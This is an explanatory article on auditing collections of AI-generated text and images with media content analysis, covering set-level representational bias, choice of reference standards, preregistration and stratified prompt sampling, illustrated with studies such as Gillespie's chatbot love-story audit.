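# Auditing Sets of AI-Generated Outputs with Media Content Analysis

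## Why some harms appear only across many outputs

To audit a set of AI-generated outputs, auditors collect many texts, images or videos from a generative model, record what each one contains using fixed rules, and examine the totals. They do this because some harms of these models are set-level patterns, which are properties of a collection that no single output has, such as a group's share of the characters or its complete absence. Scholars of television, magazines and advertising have used this method, called content analysis, since the middle of the twentieth century.

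*Generative AI and the politics of visibility* (Gillespie, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small study from the early months of public chatbots. Gillespie wrote five short prompts and entered each one about fifty times in OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard, and both the "balanced" and "creative" modes of Microsoft's Bing AI. He collected all the responses between 29 March and 14 April 2023 because companies often change such tools without notice. The tools sometimes refused, mostly when the prompt described a fight between a white man and a black man. Gillespie and his research assistants coded the remaining 954 responses.

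Four of the five prompts were unmarked, meaning they didn't specify a characteristic such as gender or sexuality, so the model had to supply it. The term comes from sociolinguistics. People say "gay wedding" but hardly ever "straight wedding", because "wedding" alone suggests the more common kind.

One prompt asked for a three-paragraph romance that follows two people from their first meeting to a happy ending. Of the 198 resulting stories, 177 paired a man with a woman. Another 20 didn't specify a pronoun for at least one partner but otherwise read like the rest, and the coders marked them "presumably straight". One story was about a queer couple. A second prompt, about a couple whose parents object to their marriage at a holiday gathering, also produced one queer couple in 200 stories, and that was the only story in which the couple's sexuality troubled the parents. Of the 154 stories that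 named the holiday, 139 chose Thanksgiving. A third prompt described someone who faces discrimination at work and goes home to cook a favourite meal. That person was a woman in 195 of 200 stories.

These numbers come from tools that ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LaMDA, which their makers have long since replaced. Even at the time, Gillespie declined to present the counts as statistical measures, since another two hundred prompts might have given a different range. He had also used his own signed-in account and could not rule out that the tools tailored their answers to him. He called the exercise an "algorithmic poke" rather than a full audit, and used the coding to see what was nearly ubiquitous, what varied and what was nearly missing. The exact shares matter little for that purpose when the count is 197 to 1.

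### What per-item review misses

The usual way to check a model's output is per-item review, in which a person or a classifier judges each output on its own as acceptable or not. One of Gillespie's love stories is about Alex, a software engineer, and Lena, a graphic designer. A reviewer would rightly accept this story and would also accept the other 197.

Neither a better reviewer nor a stricter rule would help. If half of a second batch of 198 love stories were about same-sex couples, per-item review would still reject nothing in either batch, because the batches differ in their mix of stories. To change the mix, a reviewer would have to reject some of the straight love stories, but nothing in any one story indicates which to reject. The reviewer would need to keep a running count, which means reviewing the set.

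*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between instance harms and distributional harms in language models. An instance harm comes from a single output that is harmful by itself, such as a slur, while a distributional harm appears only in aggregate. For example, the paper notes that the phrase "he was a doctor" is harmless by itself, but a model may do harm if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context doesn't specify one. A developer can simply aim to reduce the number of slurs, but addressing a distributional harm usually requires comparing some measure between groups.

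Such a pattern can be too faint to notice even in two stories laid side by side. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared bedtime stories for daughters and sons, keeping the narrator and country the same. The study asked 16 models for stories of 100 to 200 words. Across 62,873 stories, it counted words from published dictionaries of agency (roughly, assertiveness and getting things done) and communion (warmth and ties to others). After adjustment for the matched conditions, agency words were 8.5% more frequent in the stories for sons, and communion words were 6.7% less frequent. Yet both kinds of word appeared in more than 98% of the stories, whether for daughters or sons. The unadjusted agency rate was 32.14 per thousand words for daughters and 34.88 for sons, a difference of about half a word per story.

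Absence is harder still, because there is no item to review. In Gillespie's workplace stories nobody suffered discrimination over a disability, a pregnancy, immigration status or caste. Of the 376 jobs that the love stories specified, seven were not white-collar. A reviewer can look at a doubtful story and argue about it, but nobody can pull up the story about caste that no tool wrote. The category has to come from outside the outputs, from someone who knows what might have been there and puts it on the list before counting. (How many outputs it takes before a count of zero means much is a statistical question in its own right.)

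Newer models have produced similar near-absences. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku about 200 times for a brief, realistic love story about a nurse. Three AI judges scored each story on whether the couple was different-sex or same-sex. The scores averaged 0.990 for different-sex couples and 0.000 for same-sex couples.

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, complete 23,800 very short stories about a talking animal of unstated gender. The models made the animal female in 513 stories (2.2%) and male in 40.6%. When readers of a data-journalism site completed an almost identical story, 13.4% made the animal female. In most of the models' stories, the animal was "it" or had no pronoun. A reviewer who read one of these stories might well approve of its neutrality. Finkley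 and colleagues argue that this neutrality makes matters worse, because each story looks fair while female characters nearly disappear from the set and male ones remain.

### Why nobody sees the set

Television also had patterns of this sort, and researchers found them because anyone could record a week of programmes and count. Gillespie argues that advocates and scholars can examine who appears in media representations because these are publicly available as a whole. Generated output is not, in his view, because a chatbot produces its text one instance at a time, for one user.

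Gillespie asks the reader to imagine that the 200 requests for a love story had come from 200 different people. Of these, 199 would each have received a straight love story and had little reason to wonder how rarely the tool writes any other kind. The remaining user would have received a love story between two men, and might think the tool was progressive or malfunctioning, or take the story as proof of a political agenda. Having seen only one result each, none of the 200 could tell which explanation was right. Following the media scholar André Brock, Gillespie adds that people often assume a widely used application shows everyone else much the same thing. He points out that retuning the model would not solve this, since each user would still see only their own results.

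A company that stores its users' conversations could assemble a set of outputs from its own records, but outsiders could not. Some outputs do become public, and researchers have collected AI-generated images from X and Instagram. But people choose which images to post, and someone who discards nine and posts the tenth makes the sample less representative of what the model produced. The practical way for an outsider to learn what a model tends to produce is to prompt it many times and keep every output.

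The result is a set of outputs that no user ever received, made by an auditor to represent what many users receive separately. Gillespie acknowledges this limit. His study examines what the tools produce in isolation, which is the first of three levels in the framework of *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). The other two are people's actual use of a system and its wider effects on society. The study also covers what the tools write by default rather than what they can write, since they did write about two men in love whenever he asked.

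### Content analysis and symbolic annihilation

AI researchers had already measured harms across outputs. Of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues mapped in 2022, 13 measured distributional harms. But the texts in them were mostly short, such as sentences, tweets and brief questions. A story has a cast, occupations, a plot and an ending, and researchers have to decide how to record these so that a second person would record them the same way. Media researchers had long been working on this problem.

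In content analysis, researchers systematically code a sample of messages by written rules, so that others can repeat the analysis. Edgar Dale published *The Content of Motion Pictures* in 1935. In *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978), Tuchman traced content analyses of magazine fiction to 1949 and the first systematic analysis of television to 1954.

The steps of media content analysis have changed little. Researchers begin with a question that counting can answer and define the body of messages it concerns, such as a season of prime-time drama. They draw a sample and choose the unit of analysis, which is the item to be coded and may be a character, a scene, an image or a whole story. They write a codebook that defines each variable and its categories and explains how to decide doubtful cases. Two or more trained coders then apply it independently to the same material,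 and the researchers calculate how far they agree. If agreement is poor, the researchers improve the codebook or the training. Once agreement is good, the coders finish the sample, and the researchers tabulate the codes and compare them with some standard. Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026) describe a recent study that applied this procedure to 600 images from 15 AI image generators, all prompted on the subject of menstruation. Two coders independently coded 60 of the images to test the codebook.

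The interest in totals owes much to George Gerbner, a communication researcher who began tracking American television drama in the late 1960s. Gerbner (1970) argued in *Cultural Indicators* that the mass production and rapid distribution of messages create new symbolic environments. Studying one programme reveals little about the environment people live in, so Gerbner's project took whole weeks of network drama and recorded who appeared, who committed violence and who suffered it. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* lists this "message system analysis" as one of three strands, alongside research on how institutions produce messages and how heavy viewing shapes beliefs about the real world. The data covered 1,674 programmes and 4,785 major characters by the time Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) published *Trends in Network Television Drama and Viewer Conceptions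 of Social Reality, 1967-1979*.

Gerbner also supplied a phrase that later writers took up. He wrote in 1972 that to appear in the fictional world signifies social existence, and "absence means symbolic annihilation". Tuchman widened the term to cover groups that the media condemn or trivialise, as well as those they leave out. As evidence of absence, she showed that men's share of the characters in prime-time drama had hardly changed, from 68% in 1952 to 74% in 1973, while women were 51% of the American population. Her evidence of trivialisation came from the roles women did play. In one hospital soap opera, the male physicians operated, while the female physicians, though supposedly competent, mostly fetched case histories and filled out forms. One police drama with a largely male cast proves nothing, and its producers could defend every casting decision in it, but two decades of such casting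 are harder to defend.

A tally can show that a pattern exists without showing its cause, and Tuchman's explanation was weaker than her counts. She relied on what she called the reflection hypothesis, the idea that mass media mirror a society's dominant values. According to Kitch (1997), most histories of women's media images from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s rested on it. Tuchman suspected that television's need to sell large audiences to advertisers caused much of the harm. If so, public television should have treated women better, but the best study she could find reported that it conveyed the same message about them, so she concluded that commerce was not solely responsible. The twenty-first-century essay *Gender* notes the early work's "extraordinary confidence". Gillespie was more careful and avoided speculating about why the tools wrote what they did.

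### Kinds of harm and kinds of bias

Researchers on AI fairness commonly distinguish between allocative and representational harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system distributes resources, opportunities or services, such as loans or jobs, unfairly. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts people unfairly because of who they are. The audits described here deal mainly with representational harm, because they examine outputs such as love stories, which aren't used to decide who gets a loan. Rauh and colleagues note that representational harm often contributes to allocative harm and can also do damage in its own right.

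Definitions differ on whether leaving people out counts as a harm. Rauh and colleagues speak of someone "represented or referred to" in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way, which, read literally, requires the output to depict or mention that person. Other definitions include absence. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* counts failing to represent a group as unfair representation. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists erasing social groups alongside stereotyping them, demeaning them and denying people the chance to identify themselves, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) mentions minimising a group's existence. An auditor should adopt one of the wider definitions, because the narrow one would not count the missing love stories as a harm.

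Auditors can measure bias by counting outputs, but they cannot directly observe harm to people this way. Media researchers distinguish two kinds of bias. Representational bias means that a group appears more or less often than it should by a stated standard. Presentational bias means that groups are shown in systematically different ways, for example in pose, role or expression. Döring and colleagues link the first to the marginalisation of groups that seldom appear, and the second to discrimination against groups that appear as stereotypes. In Tuchman's terms, the first corresponds fairly well to absence and the second to condemnation or trivialisation.

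Both occur in Gillespie's love stories. Queer couples are almost missing, which is representational bias by nearly any standard. Because nearly all the couples are heterosexual, women and men appear in about equal numbers, but they have different jobs. Among the graphic designers are 50 women and 7 men, while the software engineers include 41 men and 7 women. The workplace stories show why an auditor has to code for both. Women are the protagonists in 195 of the 200 stories, which would look like generous representation if the auditor counted only their share, but in each of those 195 stories the woman is the one who faces discrimination and goes home to cook.

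## Choosing the pattern to measure and the standard to compare it with

Gillespie found only one queer love story in 198, a result lopsided enough to be clear without a formal hypothesis. Most audits produce less lopsided numbers, and their interpretation depends on what the auditor claimed beforehand and what the auditor compares them with.

The complaint that a model stereotypes nurses is too vague for any result to prove it wrong. It seems justified if every generated nurse is a woman, and it still seems justified if a third are men but only the women smile. To address this problem, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a framework from the social sciences that separates the background concept (everything people mean by stereotyping) from the systematized concept (one explicit definition of it), the measurement instruments (such as a codebook or a classifier) and the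 measurements themselves. People can then debate the definition separately from the counting. For example, a nurse might object that the real insult is how often generated nurses merely fetch things for doctors. That objection is about the definition, so coding gender more accurately won't settle it.

A narrower version of the complaint can turn out to be false: "Asked for a photo of a nurse at work, this version of the model shows men in a smaller share of images than their share of employed nurses in the United States in 2024." *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) predicted that three image generators would depict men more often than women. The prediction failed when the prompt asked for a portrait of a "person", because women were in the majority. Men outnumbered women when it asked for a "competent person". Either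 result would have confirmed a prediction of "gender bias" alone.

### Five patterns and a claim for each

An audit can target at least five kinds of set-level pattern. Each has a testable version for nurses.

| Pattern | Testable claim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Fewer than 1 in 100 stories about a nurse mention that the nurse has a disability | A threshold chosen beforehand |
| Over- or under-representation | Men are a smaller share of generated nurses than of employed US nurses | Workforce statistics |
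| Stereotyped presentation | When the prompt specifies gender, female nurses smile in a larger share of images than male nurses | The male nurses in the same set |
| Association between attributes | In stories with one nurse and one doctor, the nurse is a woman more often than the doctor is | The doctors in the same stories |
| Sameness | Two generated stories give the nurse the same first name more often than two human-written ones do | Human stories written to the same prompt |

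The absence claim needs a threshold because a single counterexample would defeat "never", however rare the group remained.

When the prompt specifies the group, as in "a woman firefighter", the share of women in the images is uninformative, so the main concern is how the women are presented. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, generated pairs of images for 20 occupations on four image generators. Each pair started from the same random noise, and only "man" was changed to "woman" in the prompt. On all four generators, the men more often performed the task, while the women more often posed or stood idle. Women also looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average. When the prompts named no occupation, the difference in activity disappeared, so the word "woman" alone can't explain it, but the women still looked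 younger. Simpler measures, such as whether people smile, can also capture presentation. In 602 images from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found that 72.9% of the women smiled, compared with 29.5% of the men.

A set of outputs can associate a group with particular roles even when every overall share looks fair, as with the gendered jobs in Gillespie's love stories. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) looked for such associations in about 2.3 million images of everyday situations and found women associated with care and men with technical and physical work.

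Outputs can also be repetitive even when they represent a group in fair proportion. For example, a model could match the proportion of male nurses in the workforce but make every one of them a former army medic named Marcus.

### Where the standards come from

The claims about presentation and association compare groups inside the set, usually against a standard of no difference. Claims about over-representation need a standard from outside the set. For *Overrepresentation and Underrepresentation of African Americans and Latinos as Lawbreakers*, Dixon and Linz (2000) coded a random sample of local television news in Los Angeles and Orange counties. Latinos were significantly more likely than white people to appear as lawbreakers, yet they made up a smaller share of lawbreakers on the news than in California's crime reports. Both findings can be true because the first compares groups within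 the news and the second compares the news with crime reports. Dixon and Linz argue that anyone who says a group appears too often must compare the programmes with a measure from outside television.

For an audit of generated output, that outside measure is the reference standard, the distribution with which the auditor compares the outputs. Kay, Matuszek and Munson set out the main options in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), before image generators existed. They downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013 and paid online workers to label the people in them. They could compare 45 of the occupations with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The search results slightly exaggerated whichever gender was in the majority, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). They also slightly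 under-represented women. For an occupation that was half women, the researchers' model predicted about 45% women in the images.

Kay and colleagues then described three models that a search engine could follow. A stereotype model keeps or increases the exaggeration, a reality model matches the workforce, and a balanced model moves towards equal numbers. Kay and colleagues declined to choose between them. The models were options for designing search engines, but auditors have since used the reality and balanced models to judge image generators.

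*Population and workforce statistics* are public, so anyone can check them, and a departure from them is easy to explain to a developer. But an auditor who uses them accepts the present workforce as the target, including whatever discrimination produced it. Women were 3.5% of US electricians in 2025, according to the Institute for Women's Policy Research fact sheet *Numbers Matter Women Working in Construction in 2025* (2026), so a model that drew 7 women among 200 electricians would meet this standard. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of AI-written occupational personas, used Bureau of Labor Statistics data for comparison but cautioned that they are "not a normative standard".

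Official figures also reflect how officials collect them. The Illinois News Bureau describes a later study in which Dixon found that black people were 19% of violent perpetrators in network and cable news but 39% of those arrested. Compared with arrests, the news showed too few black offenders. An editor who raised the share to match would be assuming that arrest records show who commits crime, when they also depend on whom the police choose to arrest. Auditors also need to decide which country's figures to use for a model that people use worldwide, and whether a census has categories that coders can recognise in an image.

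*Equal shares* require no outside data, so they suit prompts for which no statistics exist. Weinmann and colleagues used this standard for their portraits of a "person". The choice of standard hardly matters for that prompt, since about half of all people are women, but it matters a great deal for electricians, most of whom are men. Equal shares also depend on the auditor's list of categories. One audit of image generators expected 50% for each of two genders and 10% for each of ten skin tones, so adding an eleventh skin tone would have lowered the fair share of the other ten. If the list has only two genders, the fair share of non-binary people is zero. For sexuality, few people have asked for as many queer love stories as straight ones, which equal shares would require.

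*Existing media*, such as image search results, advertising or the model's own training data, help an auditor see what the model adds. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias as the gap between the observed share and an "ideal reference distribution", but it also measures how far bias shifts between the training data and the output. A company replacing a stock-photo library with a generator may reasonably want to know whether the generator is worse. But a model can pass this test by repeating an old imbalance. A generator whose characters were 74% men would pass if the standard were Tuchman's count of prime-time drama in 1973. In practice, this standard comes close to Kay and colleagues' stereotype model.

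### What users consider appropriate

Auditors could also ask users which proportions they find appropriate. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 719 people in the United States, representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first answered 15 questions about American statistics. Six asked for the proportion of men or women among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists, and the other nine disguised the purpose. (Participants apparently read "kindergartner" as a kindergarten teacher, since they put men at 21%.) Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images of ten people from one assigned category, with zero to ten women per image, and chose the mix they found appropriate.

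In every category, the average share that participants chose as appropriate differed from an even split, leaning toward the gender they thought more common. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, it didn't differ significantly from the share they believed to be real. Answers were similar for women and men, and for people with low and high scores on a sexism scale.

Individual answers varied more. Only 26% of participants chose exactly the proportion they had estimated. Another 5% chose an even split, 12% put the less common gender in the majority, and 14% wanted only the dominant gender even though they believed the category was mixed. Richter and colleagues consider 26% a lower bound, since many other participants' choices differed from their estimates by only one person in ten, and they may have forgotten what they had estimated.

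The experiment supports a preference for perceived reality across the six categories, but the support is much weaker for CEOs, the category that fits it worst. CEO is a prestigious job where the shortage of women is a familiar complaint. Summing the reported response patterns shows that 64% of participants in the CEO group chose fewer men than they believed there were, compared with 28% in the firefighter group. On average, participants in the CEO group wanted a share of men about 14 percentage points below their own estimate.

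The standard in this experiment was also perceived reality, which can differ from official figures. Participants estimated that 80% of CEOs are men, but the share is about 90% in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. The study covered one characteristic in one country. Participants also saw ten people at once, whereas someone who asks a generator for a CEO may see only one.

Richter and colleagues leave open which standard is right, and say that a clearer preference could not settle it. But they think designers who depart from what users expect should state their reasons. That seems fair, especially since the preference was not limited to men or to people with sexist attitudes.

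If images help to form people's perceptions of reality, an auditor who uses those perceptions as the standard is also partly judging new images by old ones. To test for such an influence, Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in an occupation, waited two weeks, showed them search results with an altered gender mix and asked again. The new estimates moved slightly towards the altered results. According to the fitted model, replacing an all-male set with an all-female one would raise the estimate by about 7 percentage points. The effect was small, and the researchers measured it immediately after exposure.

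Gillespie rejects the search for a correct share. He asks whether queer love stories should match the proportion of queer people in the population, and if so, whether that means the population of America or the world. Some people want more such stories and some want fewer. He argues that any figure is a political choice, and that the deeper problem is that design teams at a handful of companies get to make it. His own coding shows that the judgment of a count depends on the standard used. One of his 200 workplace stories concerned discrimination against a transgender person, which he thought was perhaps reasonable numerically but far too little given the recent public attention to the issue.

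The objection is stronger against a company that sets a target than against an auditor who reports a gap. Gillespie himself accepts that these systems could be less disproportionate, and one queer couple in 198 is below any population estimate an auditor would be likely to use. An auditor can report the distance from several standards and let readers decide which matters to them. An auditor who reports only one distance, without defending the choice, takes a side in the dispute.

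### One output, three verdicts

The choice of standard can reverse a finding. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial image models with prompts that left gender unspecified. (Contreras works for Aymara, the company behind the test.) Twenty-five of the prompts described stereotypically female jobs, and men appeared in 22.5% of the 324 resulting images.

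| Standard | Men's share under the standard | Gap in the images | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50.0% | −27.5 points | Far too few men |
| Global workforce | 19.7% | +2.8 points | No clear difference |
| US workforce | 17.0% | +5.5 points | Too many men |

The verdicts use a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, calculated as if the 324 images were independent. The images came from only 25 prompts and 13 models, so the real margin is probably wider, perhaps wide enough to cover the US gap as well. The workforce figures are also uncertain, because Contreras had four language models look them up and took the median.

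Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes relative to labour data. This is true for stereotypically male jobs, where men were 93.0% of the people depicted but 81.1% of US workers. But for stereotypically female jobs, the images were less segregated than the US workforce. Someone who thinks equal shares are the right standard would still call both results biased, but wouldn't say that the models "amplify" stereotypes.

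### What to fix before generating anything

With three verdicts available, an auditor who picks the standard after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion. Generated output adds a further temptation, since another batch costs little and a slightly different prompt may give a more striking number. A preregistration guards against both. It is a dated document, lodged with a public registry, that states the claims and methods before data collection begins. For an audit, it should fix at least the following:

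- **The claim.** State its direction, the smallest difference that would matter and the result that would count against it.
- **The model.** Give the version, the settings and the dates of collection. Weinmann and colleagues collected images twice, four weeks apart, to reduce the risk of reporting a passing fluctuation.
- **The prompts and outputs.** Give the exact wording, the number of outputs per prompt and the rule for refusals and unusable results. Weinmann and colleagues had to replace 59 Midjourney images, for reasons such as a hidden face.
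- **The codes.** Attach the codebook and say which variables will test the claim.
- **The standard.** Name the country, table and year, and any other standards that the report will include. "BLS data" is too vague. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its 2025 averages omit October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection, and so are not strictly comparable with other years.

A registered plan can still fail. Weinmann and colleagues had planned to code each face as smiling or not smiling, but every DALL·E face smiled and almost no Midjourney face did, so the code could not reveal a difference between women and men. They measured the curve of the lips instead and reported the change to their plan. A small pilot, run before registration and left out of the final count, would probably have exposed the problem.

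An auditor who doesn't know all the relevant details in advance can preregister a procedure for finding them instead of a finished list. Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to discover which postures and objects differed between images of women and men, so they had an AI model describe the images without mentioning gender. They built their list of visual features from those descriptions and froze it before comparing the two groups.

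## Choosing which prompts and outputs to sample

A claim about AI-generated depictions of nurses needs a population, the full set of outputs that the claim describes. Gerbner's researchers could use the television schedule to list every drama that the networks broadcast in a week, then sample from that list. A generative model has no equivalent list, because it produces outputs only when prompted and can respond to the same prompt any number of times. The auditor therefore has to define the population before sampling from it.

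The definition of the population covers the prompts, the product and its version, the settings, the users and the dates. "Stories by ChatGPT" names only the product. A usable definition would be "stories that the free version of this chatbot writes in March, on default settings, for new users who ask in English for a short story about a nurse". This population is narrow, but a second auditor working in the same month could sample it too and check the result.

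### Which product, and by which route

Most people use an AI model through a chat interface on a website or in an app, while programmers connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). Auditors like the API because a short script can send thousands of requests overnight. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that chatbot users don't encounter the API. Chat interfaces can add moderation filters and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message.

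For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families through both the API and the chat interface. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a social bias benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower through the chat interface (90.8% to 93.9%). The researchers also tried to imitate the interface by adding publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests. For the five systems with such prompts, the average size of the gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4.

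These were mostly questions with right answers, unlike a request for a love story. The companies also don't disclose whether both routes lead to exactly the same model, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which is somewhat closer to an audit of content, compared seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires. It found lower hostility scores through the API than through the chat interface, although one might expect the interface to have the stronger safety restrictions. Since auditors can't predict the direction of the difference, those who want to describe what the public receives should collect from the interface. Terms of service may restrict automated collection there, which leaves some auditors with the API or collecting outputs by hand. An API audit is still worth doing if its claims are limited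 to the API.

### What a constructed week does

Even researchers with a complete list of outputs have to decide which ones to read. For newspapers, they often use a constructed week, which takes one random Monday, one random Tuesday and so on from a longer period. Riffe, Aust and Lacy (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Random, Consecutive Day and Constructed Week Sampling*, tested this method on a small evening and Sunday newspaper. Coders had already examined every issue from February to July 1988 and counted 2,774 local stories in 182 days, an average of 15.2 a day. Riffe and colleagues treated those days as the population, so they could measure how far each sample's average was from the true one.

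They drew 20 samples by each of three methods, at each of four sizes from seven days to 28. The seven-day samples gave these results:

| Method | Range of the 20 sample averages (stories per day) | Samples within two standard errors of the true average |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed week | 3.8 | 100% |
| Seven random days | 7.8 | 95% |
| Seven consecutive days | 8.3 | 85% |

The constructed week did well because the amount of local news depended heavily on the day of the week. Sundays averaged 24.77 local stories and Saturdays 9.81, since newspapers print more pages when they sell more advertising. A constructed week always includes exactly one Sunday, while seven random days might include three or none. Based on the published averages, differences between days of the week made up at least 46% of the variance in the daily counts, and a constructed week removes that part of the sampling error.

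Seven consecutive days also include exactly one Sunday, but they did worst. Because they all come from the same week, an unusual week affects all of them. A good sample has to cover each kind of day and spread over the whole period.

The study covered a single newspaper and a single variable, and 20 samples is a small number for comparing ranges. Later research supported the method but indicated that more weeks were needed. Riffe and colleagues had suggested that one constructed week was enough for six months of newspapers and two for a year. *The Efficiency of Constructed Week Sampling for Content Analysis of Online News* (2007) again found constructed weeks more efficient than the alternatives, but six months of an online news aggregator required between two and five, depending on the variable. In simulations with five years of four daily newspapers, a minimum of six constructed weeks was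 most efficient for estimating either one year or all five.

The constructed week is a form of stratified sampling, in which researchers divide the population into groups, called strata, that are likely to differ in content, and then sample from every group. Days of the week are useful strata for newspapers because advertising follows a weekly cycle. There is little reason to expect a chatbot to write more queer love stories on some days than on others, so an auditor would gain little by sampling its output by day of the week. With generated output, the first place to look for variation is the prompt.

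### Building a stratified set of prompts

The share of images showing each ethnic group can depend as much on the topics chosen for the prompts as on the model. For *Pixels of Prejudice*, Elhosary (2025) generated 1,200 images with OpenAI's DALL·E 3 on seven news topics: poverty, migration, social movements, global health, economic instability, terrorism and the Gaza war. Where the prompt left ethnicity open, 59.8% of the images showed Westerners and 26.2% showed Arabs or other Middle Easterners. Terrorists were almost always Arab or Middle Eastern, and refugees often were too, while prompts about health, the economy and social movements mostly produced Western-looking people. If the topics had included sport and cookery instead of terrorism and the Gaza war, the 26.2% figure would probably have been much lower.

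Wording can matter just as much, as Weinmann and colleagues showed with prompts for a "person" and a "competent person". Elhosary asked for a poor family in a food line and got dark-skinned people in tattered clothes. Adding the word "hopeful" to the prompt produced lighter-skinned, well-groomed people with blue eyes.

For an audit of nurses in generated stories, the strata could look like this:

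| Stratum | Levels | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A night shift, a family holiday, a dispute at work | The nurse's role and the other characters |
| Genre | Realistic story, thriller, bedtime story | Who acts and who needs rescuing |
| Language | English, Spanish | Names, setting and grammatical gender |
| Wording | Five ways of making the same request | Associations of a particular word |

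Three topics, three genres, two languages and five wordings make 90 combinations. Auditors who can't test all 90 can leave some out at random, as long as each topic, genre, language and wording still appears with a mixture of the others. If they used one wording for all the thrillers and another for all the bedtime stories, they couldn't tell the effect of the genre from the effect of the wording. How many outputs to collect for each combination is a separate calculation.

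In a constructed week, the Monday is chosen at random rather than by the researcher's preference. The same principle applies to prompts. An auditor can list thirty suitable topics and draw three at random, which gives some basis for generalising to the other 27. If the auditor picks three topics by hand, the results apply to those topics, and generalising further is a matter of judgment.

An unmarked prompt in one language may have no direct translation in another. English "nurse" leaves gender open, but Spanish speakers ordinarily use *enfermera* for a woman and *enfermero* for a man, and the masculine form can also be generic. An auditor who translates "a story about a nurse" as *una historia sobre una enfermera* has asked for a woman, so getting one is not evidence of the model's default. *Una persona que trabaja en enfermería* ("a person who works in nursing") avoids the problem but sounds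 stiffer, so the English version should include an equally stiff wording for comparison. In Turkish and Finnish, the output is harder to code because pronouns don't show gender, and coders may have only the character's name to go on.

Strata also need weights if the auditor wants one overall figure. Newspaper researchers can weight the days of the week equally because each is a seventh of the calendar, but prompts have no such natural proportions. Suppose that women are 95% of the nurses in a model's romances and 60% in its thrillers. With equal weights, the overall share is 77.5%, which is correct as an average of the two genres. If users ask for nine romances for every thriller, the share in the stories they receive is 91.5%. An auditor who doesn't know how often people ask for each genre should report the genres separately and describe any average as an average over the chosen prompts.

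### Invented prompts, real prompts and the news

Most auditors invent their prompts, as Gillespie did. An invented prompt can leave out the characteristic under study, and other researchers can reuse it. But a list of invented prompts reflects what its author already suspects. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, warn that such prompts may not match what people use chatbots for or the mix of people who use them.

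Usage logs, which record what people actually typed, would solve part of this problem. Companies hold most of these logs, but some prompts are public. *'Doll-like' girls and 'narrow-waisted' men* (2026) used more than 2,000 prompts from Jimeng, a Chinese image-generation platform, to study how users describe women and men. The study kept only prompts with gendered words such as pronouns. An auditor of a model's defaults would need to keep the prompts without such words.

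Real prompts also reflect their writers' habits. Asadchy and Schich (2024) found that people who write prompts for image generators describe women at greater length than men. If users describe women in more detail, generated women will look different from generated men even when the model treats the two alike. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to know what the model adds, but not for one who wants to know which outputs circulate. Abeliuk and colleagues note that the large public collections of conversations also lack demographic information about users, and that collecting it raises questions of consent and the risk of identifying people.

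A sensible compromise is to take the topics and their proportions from usage data and then write the prompts by hand. Abeliuk and colleagues did something similar, starting from a published classification of 21 ways that people use ChatGPT and writing requests for advice in nine areas. However, they chose areas where they thought bias was likely, which is a good way to find bias but would poorly estimate how much of it a typical user encounters.

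News topics are a third source of prompts, and they suit audits of images that newsrooms might use. Elhosary chose seven topics using reports on the leading issues of 2024 and the criteria journalists use to judge newsworthiness. Each topic began with five neutral prompts, such as "poor person", and five that deliberately framed the subject, for a total of 70. The other 230 were "counter prompts", which Elhosary wrote in response to the images that had just appeared. When "poor person" produced four distressed black men, the next prompt was "poor Western person", then "poor resilient Western person", and so on.

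This is a reasonable way to find out whether users can correct a model, which was one of Elhosary's aims, but it makes the totals hard to interpret. Men made up 74.6% of the 836 images for which gender was coded as unspecified. The 70 original prompts produced 280 images, so at least 556 of the 836 came from counter prompts. The percentage therefore depends on where Elhosary saw a problem and how many times the prompt changed in response. An auditor who wants to use both kinds of prompt should fix the first set in advance, calculate percentages from that set alone, and report the follow-up prompts as a separate experiment.

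### Outputs that people have already published

Auditors can also skip prompting and collect AI-generated material that people have circulated. One advantage is that somebody has seen this material.

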